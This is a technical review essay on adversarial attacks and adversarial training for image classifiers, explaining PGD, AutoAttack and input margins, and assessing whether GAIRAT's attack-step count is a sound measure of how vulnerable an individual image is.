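# Attack Steps as a Measure of an Input's Vulnerability, and the Path-Dependence Objection

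## Background: gradient attacks and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. Adversarial training is the defence that has held up best: developers attack the training images as training goes on and teach the classifier to label the attacked versions correctly. In its standard form every image counts equally. Some later methods give more weight to the images that are easiest to attack, and one way to pick those out is to count the steps a standard attack needs before the classifier errs. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, built a training method, GAIRAT, on that count. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, replied that the count is partly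 an artefact of the attack. It can change with the route the attack takes, they argued, and it has only a handful of possible values. They proposed a continuous margin computed from the classifier's output probabilities instead. (Three of them had also been authors of GAIRAT, so this is not a quarrel between rival schools.)

Judging the dispute takes some knowledge of what the attack does at each step, and of how little it proves when it fails.

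### Scores, probabilities and loss

An image classifier computes one raw score for each class. These scores are the logits, and the predicted class is the one with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into positive numbers that sum to one, which people treat as probabilities:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σⱼ exp(z(j))

Suppose a classifier gives a picture of a cat logits of 4 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for ship. Softmax converts these to probabilities of roughly 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the true class y, so L = −log p(y) is about 0.33 here. The loss approaches zero as that probability approaches 1, and rises without limit as it approaches zero.

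The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. Moving an image across it changes the predicted label.

Multiplying the classifier's logits by ten doesn't change its prediction of "cat" in the example or its prediction for any other input, so the decision boundary stays in the same place. But the probability of "cat" in the example rises to 0.99995, and the loss falls to about 0.00005. The scale of the logits affects softmax and cross-entropy but not the decision, which is why attacks that follow the loss can fail.

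### Which changes the attacker may make

An attack needs a limit on how much it can change an image, since replacing a cat with a ship would trivially change the classifier's prediction. The usual limit is a perturbation bound ε, which lets the attacker change every pixel, but none by more than ε. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the common choice on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes, is 8/255, or about 3% of the range. Researchers typically use 4/255 on ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand classes, and 0.3 on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits. The set of permitted images around an original is called the ε-ball, although under this per-pixel limit it is a cube.

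The rule is a convention. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that it does not describe real attackers well. They defend it as a precise minimum standard, because a classifier that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. Sensible values of ε are below 0.5, because at 0.5 an attacker can turn any picture into uniform grey.

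### Projected gradient descent

The attacker wants an image within the ball that the classifier gets wrong. Searching for errors directly is awkward because the predicted label stays constant until it flips. The loss changes smoothly, so attackers raise the loss and hope the label changes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard way to do this. (The name comes from minimisation, but the attack performs gradient ascent on the loss.) The attack runs as follows.

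1. Start at the original image x, or at a random point inside the ε-ball around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For each pixel this gives the direction, up or down, in which a small change raises the loss, and how fast.
3. Keep only the sign, and move every pixel by a fixed step size α in its own direction.
4. Project back: reset any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value to the nearest permitted value, and keep it within the valid range from 0 to 1.
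5. Repeat from line 2 until K steps are done.

In symbols, with Π for the projection:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) ]

Because the attack uses only the sign of the gradient, a pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient. To a first approximation, this gives the largest increase in loss under a per-pixel limit. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size ε from the original image.

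GAIRAT's main experiments use K = 10, α = 2/255 and ε = 8/255. With these settings, a pixel that starts at its original value and always moves in the same direction reaches the edge of the ball in four steps, and the projection then holds it there. If a random start puts the pixel at the opposite edge, it needs eight steps. Halving α doubles both numbers. Carlini and colleagues give the general rule that an attack needs more iterations when the allowed distortion is larger and fewer when the step size is larger. A step count therefore means little without α, ε and the starting rule.

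PGD also reaches different final images from different starting points. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, but the final images were about as far apart as random points in the ball. The team conjectured from the clustering of losses that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses than PGD does. Later attacks have somewhat weakened that conjecture.

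### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal of the defence as one formula, with θ for the classifier's adjustable parameters and δ for the perturbation:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The bound on δ applies to each pixel, and E is the average over images and their labels. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the permitted version of each image that has the highest loss. The developer chooses parameters in the outer minimization to keep the loss low on those versions.

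Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so PGD is used to approximate the solution. For each batch of images, standard adversarial training (AT) runs K steps of PGD against the current classifier, computes the loss on each resulting image, and updates θ to reduce the unweighted average of these losses. The attack runs all K steps even if the classifier already misclassifies the image at step two, and only the final image enters the loss. Instance reweighting uses a weighted average instead and can leave the rest of the procedure unchanged.

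Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 against a seven-step attack with a step size of 2/255. The network labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture without adversarial training. Under the same seven-step attack, it labelled 50.0% of test images correctly.

### Measuring robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is, strictly, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every permitted perturbation. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) defines it this way and adds that attacks give only upper bounds on it. A successful attack permanently removes an image from the count, but a failed one leaves it in, perhaps wrongly. In everyday use, the term means accuracy under one named attack, and the result depends a good deal on which attack is used.

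PGD-20 and PGD-100 are the algorithm above with 20 or 100 steps. The other settings vary from paper to paper. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Hitaj, Masi and colleagues, 2021) describes a common version of PGD-20 with a step size of ε/4 and one random start. More steps usually help the attacker, up to a point. Going from 7 to 20 steps lowered the Mądry network's accuracy from 50.0% to 45.8%. More random starts also help. The accuracy of the Mądry team's MNIST classifier was 93.2% under 40 steps from one start, 91.8% under 100 steps from one start, and 90.4% under 40 steps from twenty starts. So for nearly 3% of the digits, the starting point alone determined whether a 40-step attack succeeded.

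The Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack changes the objective. Carlini and Wagner (2016) designed it in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* to find the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), the attack minimises the squared distance from the original plus a constant times a penalty, which is any amount by which the highest other logit exceeds the target's. Papers on adversarial training often use "CW" for a simpler attack. Mądry and colleagues, for example, kept the logit-based loss but dropped the distance term and ran ordinary PGD on it. Their loss is the highest wrong logit minus the true one, which is the logit margin with its sign reversed. It is positive exactly when the classifier errs, whereas no fixed value of cross-entropy separates errors from correct classifications.

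In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) blamed many of PGD's failures on its fixed step size. Their Auto-PGD (APGD) begins with a step of 2ε, adds momentum from the previous move, and checks its progress at set intervals. If too few recent steps have raised the loss, or the best loss has stalled, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far. The user chooses only the number of iterations. Croce and Hein also found that ordinary PGD tends to level off after a few iterations, so they warn against judging an attack's strength by its iteration count, since PGD-100 may be hardly stronger than PGD-20.

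AutoAttack (AA), from the same paper, combines four attacks:

- APGD on cross-entropy.
- APGD on a rescaled logit margin, aimed in turn at each of nine wrong classes. The rescaling divides the difference between the true and the targeted logit by the gap between the highest logit and the average of the third- and fourth-highest, so multiplying all the logits by a positive constant changes nothing.
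- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the classifier's scores and no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on 49 published models without tuning it to any of them. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the model's original paper for all but one model, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points.

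Wang and colleagues' results for standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 show roughly how much these attacks differ on an ordinary model. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly, averaged over five training runs. ResNet-18 is a medium-sized network and WRN-32-10 a much larger one.

| Network | No attack | PGD-100 | APGD | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 84.86 | 48.91 | 47.70 | 51.61 | 44.90 |
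| WRN-32-10 | 87.80 | 49.43 | 49.12 | 53.38 | 48.46 |

CW is the weakest of the four attacks here, so a loss tied more closely to the decision does not necessarily make an attack stronger. The spread is five to seven points, and a much wider one on another model would be a reason to suspect that an attack is malfunctioning.

### What a failed attack leaves open

An attack that fools the classifier on an image shows that the image is vulnerable, but when an attack fails, a different one might still succeed, as *New CleverHans Feature* (2018), a note on a software library for such tests, points out. For example, one CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's survey kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD on cross-entropy and 0.00% under APGD on the rescaled margin. The second attack fooled the model on every image where the first had failed, within the same ε-ball.

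Part of the explanation lies in the scale of the logits. The gradient of cross-entropy is

∇L = (p(y) − 1) ∇z(y) + Σ p(i) ∇z(i), summing over the wrong classes i

When p(y) is very close to 1, every coefficient is close to 0, and finite-precision arithmetic may round the whole gradient to exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD does not move the input. Croce and Hein showed this on a published CIFAR-10 model whose gradients vanished for almost every pixel. Dividing the model's logits by a constant, which does not change its decisions, made PGD far more effective. The unscaled model still classified 79.67% of images correctly under APGD with cross-entropy, but only 40.22% under AutoAttack.

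This is a case of gradient masking, in which a model's uninformative gradients make it look robust when it isn't. Masking can be unintentional. Carlini and colleagues recommend running attacks that use no gradients. A gradient-based attack has more information and should do better, so when it does worse, masking is the likely cause. They also advise doubling the number of iterations to see whether the attack succeeds on more images. This check can miss masking, because an attack with a zero gradient gets no further in 200 steps than in 100.

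Two attacks with similar average success rates may succeed on different images, which matters for any method that scores images one at a time. On another model in Croce and Hein's survey, Square Attack alone left 20.44% of images correctly classified, and the four attacks together left 18.50%. About 2% of the test images therefore withstood the strongest single attack but were fooled by a weaker one. Carlini and colleagues recommend that evaluators take the worst result for each image across all attacks, rather than the average for the strongest single attack.

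Careful researchers have repeatedly missed such failures. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) mentions 13 defences whose evaluations overestimated robustness even though published guidelines were available. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes testing the attack by modifying the defended model so that adversarial examples certainly exist, then checking whether the attack finds them. If the attack fails this test, its results don't support claims about the original model. Passing is less conclusive, because the original may be harder to attack than the modified copy.

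Certifying an image as safe requires a proof that the network classifies every point in the ε-ball correctly. Such proofs exist for some networks, mostly those designed for verification, but Carlini and colleagues say the computation is often intractable even for networks of modest size.

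## What it means for one input to be vulnerable

At a fixed ε, an image either has an adversarial example in its ε-ball or it doesn't. A training method that gives more weight to more vulnerable images needs a finer scale. "More vulnerable" can mean at least four things: the image lies closer to the decision boundary, the classifier gets a larger share of the nearby points wrong, the loss rises higher within the ball, or a given attacker needs less work to cause an error. These measures can rank the same two images in opposite orders.

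### Distance to the decision boundary

A classifier is ε-robust at an input x if it gives every point within ε of x the same label as x itself. The input margin is the distance at which this stops being true. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, write it in two equivalent ways:

d(x) = inf { ‖δ‖ : ŷ(x + δ) ≠ ŷ(x) } = sup { ε : the classifier is ε-robust at x }

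Here ŷ is the predicted label and ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation, which under the per-pixel limit means the largest change to any pixel. The definition uses an infimum, or greatest lower bound, because a smallest label-changing perturbation may not exist. For example, if a tie on the boundary goes to the original class, the label changes only beyond the boundary, so any perturbation that changes it could be made slightly smaller. There may also be several smallest perturbations, but Liang, Liang and colleagues point out in *Implications of Solution Patterns on Adversarial Robustness* that they all have the same size, so the margin still has one value.

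The formula above compares labels with the classifier's own prediction, while other versions use the true label. The two approaches agree when the classifier gets an image right. When it gets an image wrong, the true-label version gives a margin of zero, whereas the formula above gives the distance to some other label. Training sets contain many misclassified images, so anyone designing a weighting method has to choose between the two.

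### The share of nearby points that are misclassified

Suppose an image has only two pixels, so that its ε-ball is a square of side 2ε centred on the image. In one case, the decision boundary is a vertical line ε/2 from the image, and the classifier errs everywhere beyond it. In another, the classifier errs only inside a horizontal corridor, ε/50 high, that starts at the same distance and runs to the edge of the square. The input margin is ε/2 in both cases, but an attacker who picks points at random from the square succeeds one time in four with the line and one time in 400 with the corridor. If the line moves out to 0.6ε, the image has a larger margin than in the corridor case but still has 80 times as much misclassified area around it.

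Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, measure this share directly. They add random noise η to the image and ask how often the label survives:

p(x) = P[ ŷ(x + η) = ŷ(x) ]

An image with a low p(x) is vulnerable. Estimating p(x) by sampling requires about 10,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 20 minutes on a graphics processor for 50 CIFAR-10 images. Han and colleagues' estimators, which treat the decision boundaries as flat near the image, took a few seconds.

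Random noise is a poor guide to what an attacker can do, though, because real images have far more than two pixels. Suppose a linear classifier relies equally on all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, and the image has a margin of ε/2. An attacker can change the label by moving every value slightly more than ε/2 in the right direction. Random changes between −ε and ε mostly cancel out. Their total effect has a standard deviation of 32ε, and the label changes only at 1,536ε, which is 48 standard deviations away, so random sampling would in practice never find an error.

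In *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, Olivier and Raj (2023) therefore measure density indirectly, using a measure called adversarial sparsity that can be applied under the per-pixel limit. They worried that a defence could remove 99% of the adversarial perturbations around every image and still score 0% robust accuracy.

1. Pick a random corner of the ε-ball, where every pixel value has changed by the full ε, and a random ordering of the pixel values.
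2. Let an attacker flip only the first m values in that ordering, from +ε to −ε or the reverse, and hold the rest fixed.
3. Search for the smallest m at which the attacker can fool the classifier.
4. Average the result over about 100 random draws.

A high number means that adversarial perturbations are rare. On CIFAR-10, the average over vulnerable images was 57 for an undefended ResNet-18 and 277 for the same network after standard adversarial training. So the images that remained vulnerable after training had become harder to attack, which robust accuracy doesn't measure.

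Sparsity reflects the number of adversarial perturbations only if they are scattered fairly evenly. Olivier and Raj mention an image that fools the classifier whenever one particular pixel value goes up, which makes half of all corners adversarial. Half the random draws therefore need no flips, while the other half need about 1,536 on average, because flipping continues until that value comes up in the ordering. The expected sparsity is about 768, so this image would look much safer than the average vulnerable image of the adversarially trained network.

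### The highest loss within the ball

Adversarial training targets the worst-case loss within the ball. A high loss usually goes with an error, but not always. Suppose the ball around a cat picture contains one point with probabilities of 0.35 for cat, 0.33 for dog and 0.32 for ship, and another with 0.45, 0.54 and 0.01. The classifier labels the first point correctly, with a loss of 1.05, and calls the second a dog, with a loss of 0.80. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy would choose the first point, which the classifier gets right. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) likewise argues that even a perfect maximiser of the loss can fail to produce an adversarial example.

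With ten classes, a correctly classified point can have a loss of almost 2.30 (the logarithm of ten), while a misclassified one can have a loss as low as 0.69 (the logarithm of two). Between these values, the loss alone doesn't determine whether the classification is correct. A robust image can therefore have a higher worst-case loss than a vulnerable one. Rescaling the logits also changes the worst-case loss, but not the margin or the share of misclassified neighbours.

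### The effort a given attacker needs

Effort can mean gradient steps, random restarts, queries to the classifier or computing time. The step count κ is one such measure. The other three notions of vulnerability depend only on the classifier and the input, once the distance measure, the region or noise to sample from, and the loss function are fixed. Effort also depends on the attack. Han and colleagues note that the ease of finding an error depends on the optimisation method as well as the size of the misclassified region, and they deliberately leave the method out of their measure.

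The effort needed to fool a classifier on an input can differ greatly from what the input's distance to the decision boundary suggests. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2019) tested a CIFAR-10 model at ε = 8/255. PGD on cross-entropy left 90.2% of images correctly classified, whether its step size was ε/10 or ε/2. FAB, their minimum-perturbation attack, left 0.3%. So nearly 90% of the images lay within 8/255 of the decision boundary, but PGD failed on them. When Croce and Hein divided the logits by a million, PGD left only 12.9% correctly classified with the smaller step and 2.5% with the larger. The division didn't change any image's distance to the boundary, but it reduced the effort needed to fool the classifier on most of them enough for PGD to succeed.

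An estimate of a quantity can depend on the attack used, even when the quantity itself doesn't. Olivier and Raj search for the smallest m with a modified PGD, so masked gradients could make an image's adversarial perturbations look rarer than they are.

### Why the exact margin is intractable

Most image classifiers are built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If the on-off pattern of the units is fixed, the network becomes a linear function, and finding the nearest boundary point is easy. But a network with n ReLU units has up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, and the nearest boundary point may lie in any of the regions they define.

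*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that deciding whether an input to a ReLU network has a label-changing perturbation is NP-complete. A ReLU network can compute any Boolean formula, so a method that always found such a perturbation when one existed could also decide whether a formula has a satisfying assignment. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in a reasonable time, so a fast method that works on every network is unlikely. The result concerns the worst case, and typical networks may be easier.

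Exact distances are still hard to compute in practice. Marro and Lombardi ran an exact solver on about 2,300 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, using networks with between 2,000 and 80,000 parameters, compared with about eleven million in a ResNet-18. The experiment took about 45,000 processor-core hours, and the solver still could not determine the exact distance for 12% of the MNIST examples and 16% of the CIFAR-10 ones.

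### Bounding the margin from above

Any misclassified point at distance d proves that the margin is at most d. Minimum-perturbation attacks look for such points as close to the original as they can, instead of searching for the highest loss inside a fixed ball. FAB does this by treating the boundary as locally flat. For a correctly classified image with true class y, it estimates the per-pixel distance from the current point to the boundary with class k as

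dₖ = |z(k) − z(y)| / ‖∇z(k) − ∇z(y)‖₁

where the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. This is the gap between two logits divided by how fast the gap can close. For a linear classifier the estimate is exact, apart from the limits on pixel values. The attack then repeats four operations.

1. Choose the class with the nearest estimated boundary.
2. Project both the current point and the original image onto that boundary, and move to a weighted average of the two projections, overshooting slightly. The pull towards the original keeps the search from drifting away.
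3. If the classifier errs at the new point, record the distance if it is the smallest so far.
4. After an error, move a tenth of the way back towards the original and continue from there.

FAB then searches briefly along the line between the best point and the original for a closer adversarial point. It has no step size to tune, and rescaling the logits doesn't change its output because the scale cancels in the formula.

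The bounds can still be loose. In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues built an attack that starts at a distant image of another class and moves along the boundary towards the original. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, it found a median straight-line distance of 1.15. The Carlini-Wagner attack found 3.24, even though Brendel and colleagues had tried many settings for it.

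Combining attacks improves the distance estimates. Marro and Lombardi ran six attacks plus random noise and kept the nearest misclassified point for each image. These distances were 2% to 5% larger on average than those from the exact solver, and a straight-line fit between the two sets explained about 99% of the variation. This is strong evidence that the estimates are accurate for small networks. The evidence for large networks is indirect, since nobody has the exact distances. Ngnawé and colleagues checked FAB by comparing the share of images that were correctly classified with an estimated margin above 8/255 to robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The two should match, and they differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points across the CIFAR-10 models. But similar totals don't guarantee that each image's estimated distance is right.

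Recent work pools more attacks. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) take the smallest distance that any of a range of attacks finds for each image and use it as the reference for grading single attacks. They note that different attacks, or one attack with different settings, can return different distances for the same image. The pooled minimum is still an upper bound on the true smallest distance, and adding another attack could lower it.

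### Three tests for a proxy

Computing the margin exactly is infeasible and bounding it takes a lot of computation, so training methods rank images by proxies that require less. Whether a proxy is good enough depends on its repeatability, validity and resolution.

A proxy is repeatable if measuring the same image on the same classifier again gives the same value. If the proxy involves an attack, the test should vary the random start, because fixing the random seed reproduces the output without showing what another start would have produced. In Mądry and colleagues' test of many random starts, the highest loss that PGD found was far more repeatable than the image at which PGD found it. A logit margin computed on the unaltered image needs no attack and repeats exactly, but this doesn't show that it measures vulnerability, since giving every image the same score would also be repeatable.

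A proxy is valid to the extent that it puts images in the same order as the notion it stands for. Kendall's rank correlation τ, which Ngnawé and colleagues use to compare logit margins with input margins, measures this. It is the number of pairs of images that the two measures order alike, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. With no ties, a τ of 0.5 means that they agree on three quarters of the pairs. Only the order counts, so an attack that overestimated every distance by 10% would still order images perfectly. Validity also depends on the notion chosen, since a proxy that orders images well by margin may order them badly by the share of misclassified neighbours. On large networks the proxy is compared with an upper bound on the margin, so two gradient-based measures may agree partly because the same masked gradients distort both.

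Resolution is the ability to tell apart images that differ in vulnerability. A test of whether an image is robust at 8/255 has only two outcomes. If half the images pass, about half of all pairs are tied, even when every result is correct. Extra decimal places don't necessarily improve resolution. If a new random start typically moves an image's estimated distance by 0.001, a gap of 0.0002 between two images is no reason to rank one above the other.

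## Counting attack steps: the measure and the argument for it

GAIRAT uses the step count as its proxy for vulnerability. Counting the steps takes almost no extra computation because adversarial training already runs the attack on every image.

The idea grew out of friendly adversarial training (FAT), an earlier method by an overlapping team. In *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) stopped PGD on each training image as soon as the classifier erred, or a few steps later, and trained on the resulting milder image. Stopping early let them track how many gradient computations the attack needed. The average rose gradually over 100 epochs (passes through the training set), with small jumps at epochs 60 and 90, when they cut the learning rate. They took the rise as a sign that the network was becoming more robust. GAIRAT applies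 the same interpretation to individual images.

### How the algorithm counts

GAIRAT's version of PGD works as follows on an image x with true class y.

1. Set the working image x₀ to x, and set κ to 0.
2. Run the classifier on the working image. If it predicts y, add 1 to κ.
3. Take one ordinary PGD step of size α and project back into the ε-ball.
4. Repeat lines 2 and 3 until K steps are done, then return the final image and κ.

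In symbols, with xₜ for the working image after t steps:

κ(x, y) = the number of t in {0, 1, …, K − 1} for which ŷ(xₜ) = y

Training uses the final image, as standard adversarial training does, and κ affects only that image's weight. PGD already runs the classifier on each working image to get the gradient, so line 2 adds only a comparison of two labels.

A κ of 0 means the classifier gets the image wrong before the attack starts. A κ of K means the classifier was right every time the algorithm checked. The algorithm never checks the image produced by the last step, so with K = 10, a κ of 10 covers both attacks that succeed at the tenth step and attacks that fail.

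The usual description of κ, as the least number of steps PGD needs to cause an error, doesn't quite match this procedure, which keeps counting after the first error. If the classifier errs at step three, recovers at step four and errs from then on, κ is 4 rather than 3. The two definitions agree if the classifier stays wrong after its first error. The pseudo-code also starts PGD at the original image, whereas the appendix to *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* describes training runs that start it at a random point in the ball. In those runs, a κ of 0 means that the classifier gets the randomly perturbed image wrong.

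The argument for weighting images by this count has four parts:

1. Networks lack the capacity to fit the attacked versions of all the training images.
2. Images near the decision boundary are easier to attack, and they matter more for shaping the boundary.
3. The count κ, or more precisely κ × α, approximates an image's distance from the boundary.
4. The weight on an image's loss should therefore fall as κ rises.

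### Whether networks run out of capacity

The evidence for the first premise is a set of training-error curves. With ordinary training, a ResNet-18 can fit the CIFAR-10 training set completely. After 100 epochs of standard adversarial training at ε = 8/255, networks of several sizes still misclassified some attacked training images, and a large increase in parameters lowered that error by only a small constant factor. The GAIRAT team then kept the ResNet-18 and varied ε from 1/255 to 16/255. The error on attacked training images rose markedly with ε, and at 16/255 the network could barely fit the unaltered images.

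Their explanation is that adversarial training makes the network give the same answer throughout a neighbourhood of each image, and that the volume of these neighbourhoods grows exponentially with the number of pixels. The appeal to volume is weak because volume alone uses up no capacity, since a single flat boundary can have an enormous region on one side. The network uses capacity when it has to bend a boundary around many neighbourhoods of different classes.

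High training error after 100 epochs may also mean that training was slow or unstable. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained a WRN-28-10, a wide network much larger than a ResNet-18, against a ten-step attack at ε = 8/255. The network reached almost 100% accuracy on the attacked training images with both standard adversarial training and TRADES, a variant that minimizes the loss on the unaltered image plus a penalty for any change the attack makes to the predicted probabilities.

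Dong and colleagues then replaced the true labels with random ones, which requires a far more complicated boundary. TRADES still reached nearly 100%. Standard adversarial training failed to converge, even when they changed the architecture, the number of attack steps, the optimiser or ε. It did converge when they started with the loss on unaltered images and gradually shifted the weight to the loss on attacked ones. Lack of capacity can't explain the failure, since the network could fit the random labels under TRADES. They traced the failure to unstable gradients.

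So the first premise is false as a general statement about large networks, but a weaker version is true. With a fixed amount of training, some networks will leave some attacked images unfitted, and the weights given to the images affect which ones. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* partly allows for this by saying that fitting the attacked data takes either very many parameters or enough epochs. The weaker version is enough for the argument, but it makes the case for reweighting depend on the length of training as well as on the network.

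### Why images near the boundary might matter more

If vulnerability means a small input margin, the first half of the second premise is true by definition. The second half needs support, and the GAIRAT paper offers an analogy with the support vector machine, an older kind of classifier whose boundary depends only on the training points closest to it.

They also recorded κ for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images while a ResNet-18 went through standard adversarial training. The number of "guarded" images, which need many steps, jumped at epoch 30, when the learning rate dropped, and kept growing. Most of the training signal then came from attacked images that the network already labelled correctly, and little came from the rare "attackable" ones. They attribute robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy falls on test images late in training while rising on training images, to this imbalance.

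The timing is consistent with this explanation, but also with others. Dong and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to models memorising all-or-nothing labels, which may be wrong for attacked images near the boundary, where a less confident prediction would be more appropriate. If they are right, giving those images more weight would not obviously reduce the overfitting.

Later work supports the broader claim that some images are more worth attacking than others. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes a method that attacks only 20–30% of each batch. Its robust accuracy nearly matched that of full adversarial training on MNIST and exceeded it on CIFAR-10 and two harder datasets. But the method selects images by how unstable the classifier is across altered copies of them, and the paper suggests that criteria based on the original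 input alone may be too limited. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) is closer to GAIRAT. One of its strategies favours images with small classifier margins, on the grounds that they are more vulnerable and affect the decision boundary more. Both methods change which images the attack alters, so they are only indirect evidence about how much each image's loss should count.

### The blocking effect

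The loss is a natural candidate for measuring which images matter, because adversarial training already computes it. Cross-entropy also gives hard images more influence without explicit weights. Its gradient with respect to the true class's logit has size 1 − p(y), where p(y) is the model's probability for the true class, so the gradient is seven times as large for an image with p(y) = 0.3 as for one with p(y) = 0.9. Established methods of concentrating on hard examples, such as AdaBoost and focal loss, also measure hardness by the loss.

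*Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* argues that this signal fades in adversarial training because of a "blocking effect". The attack raises the loss while training lowers it, so the losses on important and unimportant images become harder to tell apart. Suppose two attacked images end with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.35 on the true class. The classifier labelled the first correctly throughout the attack but misclassified the second from step three onward. The loss gradients with respect to the true logit have magnitudes of 0.55 and 0.65, a ratio of only 1.2, while their κ values are 10 and 3.

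The paper argues for the blocking effect but doesn't measure it. The nearest evidence comes from a companion paper, *Understanding the Interaction of Adversarial Training with Noisy Labels* (2021), in which Zhu, Zhang and colleagues corrupted CIFAR-10 labels and compared how well κ and the loss identified the wrong ones. When they changed 20% of the labels at random, many correctly and incorrectly labelled images had the same loss, but κ separated the two groups well. When they changed 40%, swapping classes that are easy to confuse, the losses overlapped heavily, but κ still distinguished the two groups.

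This is an advantage for κ, but the comparison used the losses of unaltered images, so it doesn't isolate an effect that concerns attacked ones. The result also points to a problem for GAIRAT, which gives heavy weight to images that one step was enough to attack, because those images were likely to be mislabelled.

A more recent experiment, in Durgule's *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), compares whole networks. Durgule trained two small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of pictures of clothing, one against attacks at ε = 0.1 and the other at ε = 0.2. Their average losses under attack followed similar curves, but their distributions of steps to failure looked clearly different. This favours step counts less than it first appears to, because the loss hardly failed. Durgule recorded the attacks at ε = 0.1, where the two networks were about equally robust, with robust accuracies of 73.0% and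 75.3%, so one would expect similar loss curves. The large gap in robust accuracy, 8.4% against 68.2%, appeared only at ε = 0.2.

### From steps to distance

Wang and colleagues dispute the third premise, that the count approximates distance. It does hold exactly in one simple case. Take two classes and a linear score

f(x) = w·x + b

where the classifier predicts the true class if f(x) > 0, and a tie counts as an error. Ignore the limits on pixel values, and let the attack start at a correctly classified image.

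The distance comes first. If no pixel changes by more than r, the score can fall by at most r‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Moving every pixel by r against the sign of its weight achieves that fall. The smallest r that brings the score down to zero is therefore

d = f(x) / ‖w‖₁

Now the steps. Cross-entropy for two classes is log(1 + exp(−f(x))). Its gradient with respect to the pixels is a negative multiple of w at every point, so its sign never changes along the way. Each PGD step moves every pixel by α against the sign of its weight, until the projection stops it at ε. After t steps the score is

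f(xₜ) = f(x) − min(tα, ε) · ‖w‖₁

which is zero or less as soon as min(tα, ε) ≥ d. If d is at most ε and K allows enough steps to reach the edge of the ball, the first error comes at

κ = ⌈d/α⌉

that is, d/α rounded up. If d is greater than ε, the attack fails and κ = K.

With α = 2/255, an image at a distance of 5/255 has a κ of 3, so κ × α gives an estimate of 6/255. When the attack succeeds, the estimate never exceeds the true distance by a full step. With ε = 8/255 and K = 10, correctly classified images can only have counts of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 10, because a straight route reaches the edge of the ball in four steps. A count of 7 is possible only if the route bends or the attack starts somewhere other than the original image.

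One part of this result holds for any network. If the attack starts at the original image and the classifier errs before the last step, the first misclassified image lies within κ × α of the original, because no pixel moves by more than α per step. κ × α is therefore an upper bound on the input margin, as are the distances from minimum-perturbation attacks. The bound can be loose. For an error at step seven it is 14/255, although the projection keeps every working image within 8/255.

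The exact formula doesn't carry over, even to a linear classifier with ten classes. The cross-entropy gradient there mixes the weights of all the wrong classes in proportion to their probabilities, so its sign can change during the attack, and it may not point toward the nearest boundary. In a deep network the gradient also changes with position. The GAIRAT team answers that adversarial training smooths the network around each image. Zhu and colleagues give some evidence of smoothing. In their experiments, ordinary training produced small pockets of the wrong class around mislabelled points, and adversarial training removed them. A smoother network should give PGD a straighter route, but experiments have to measure how straight.

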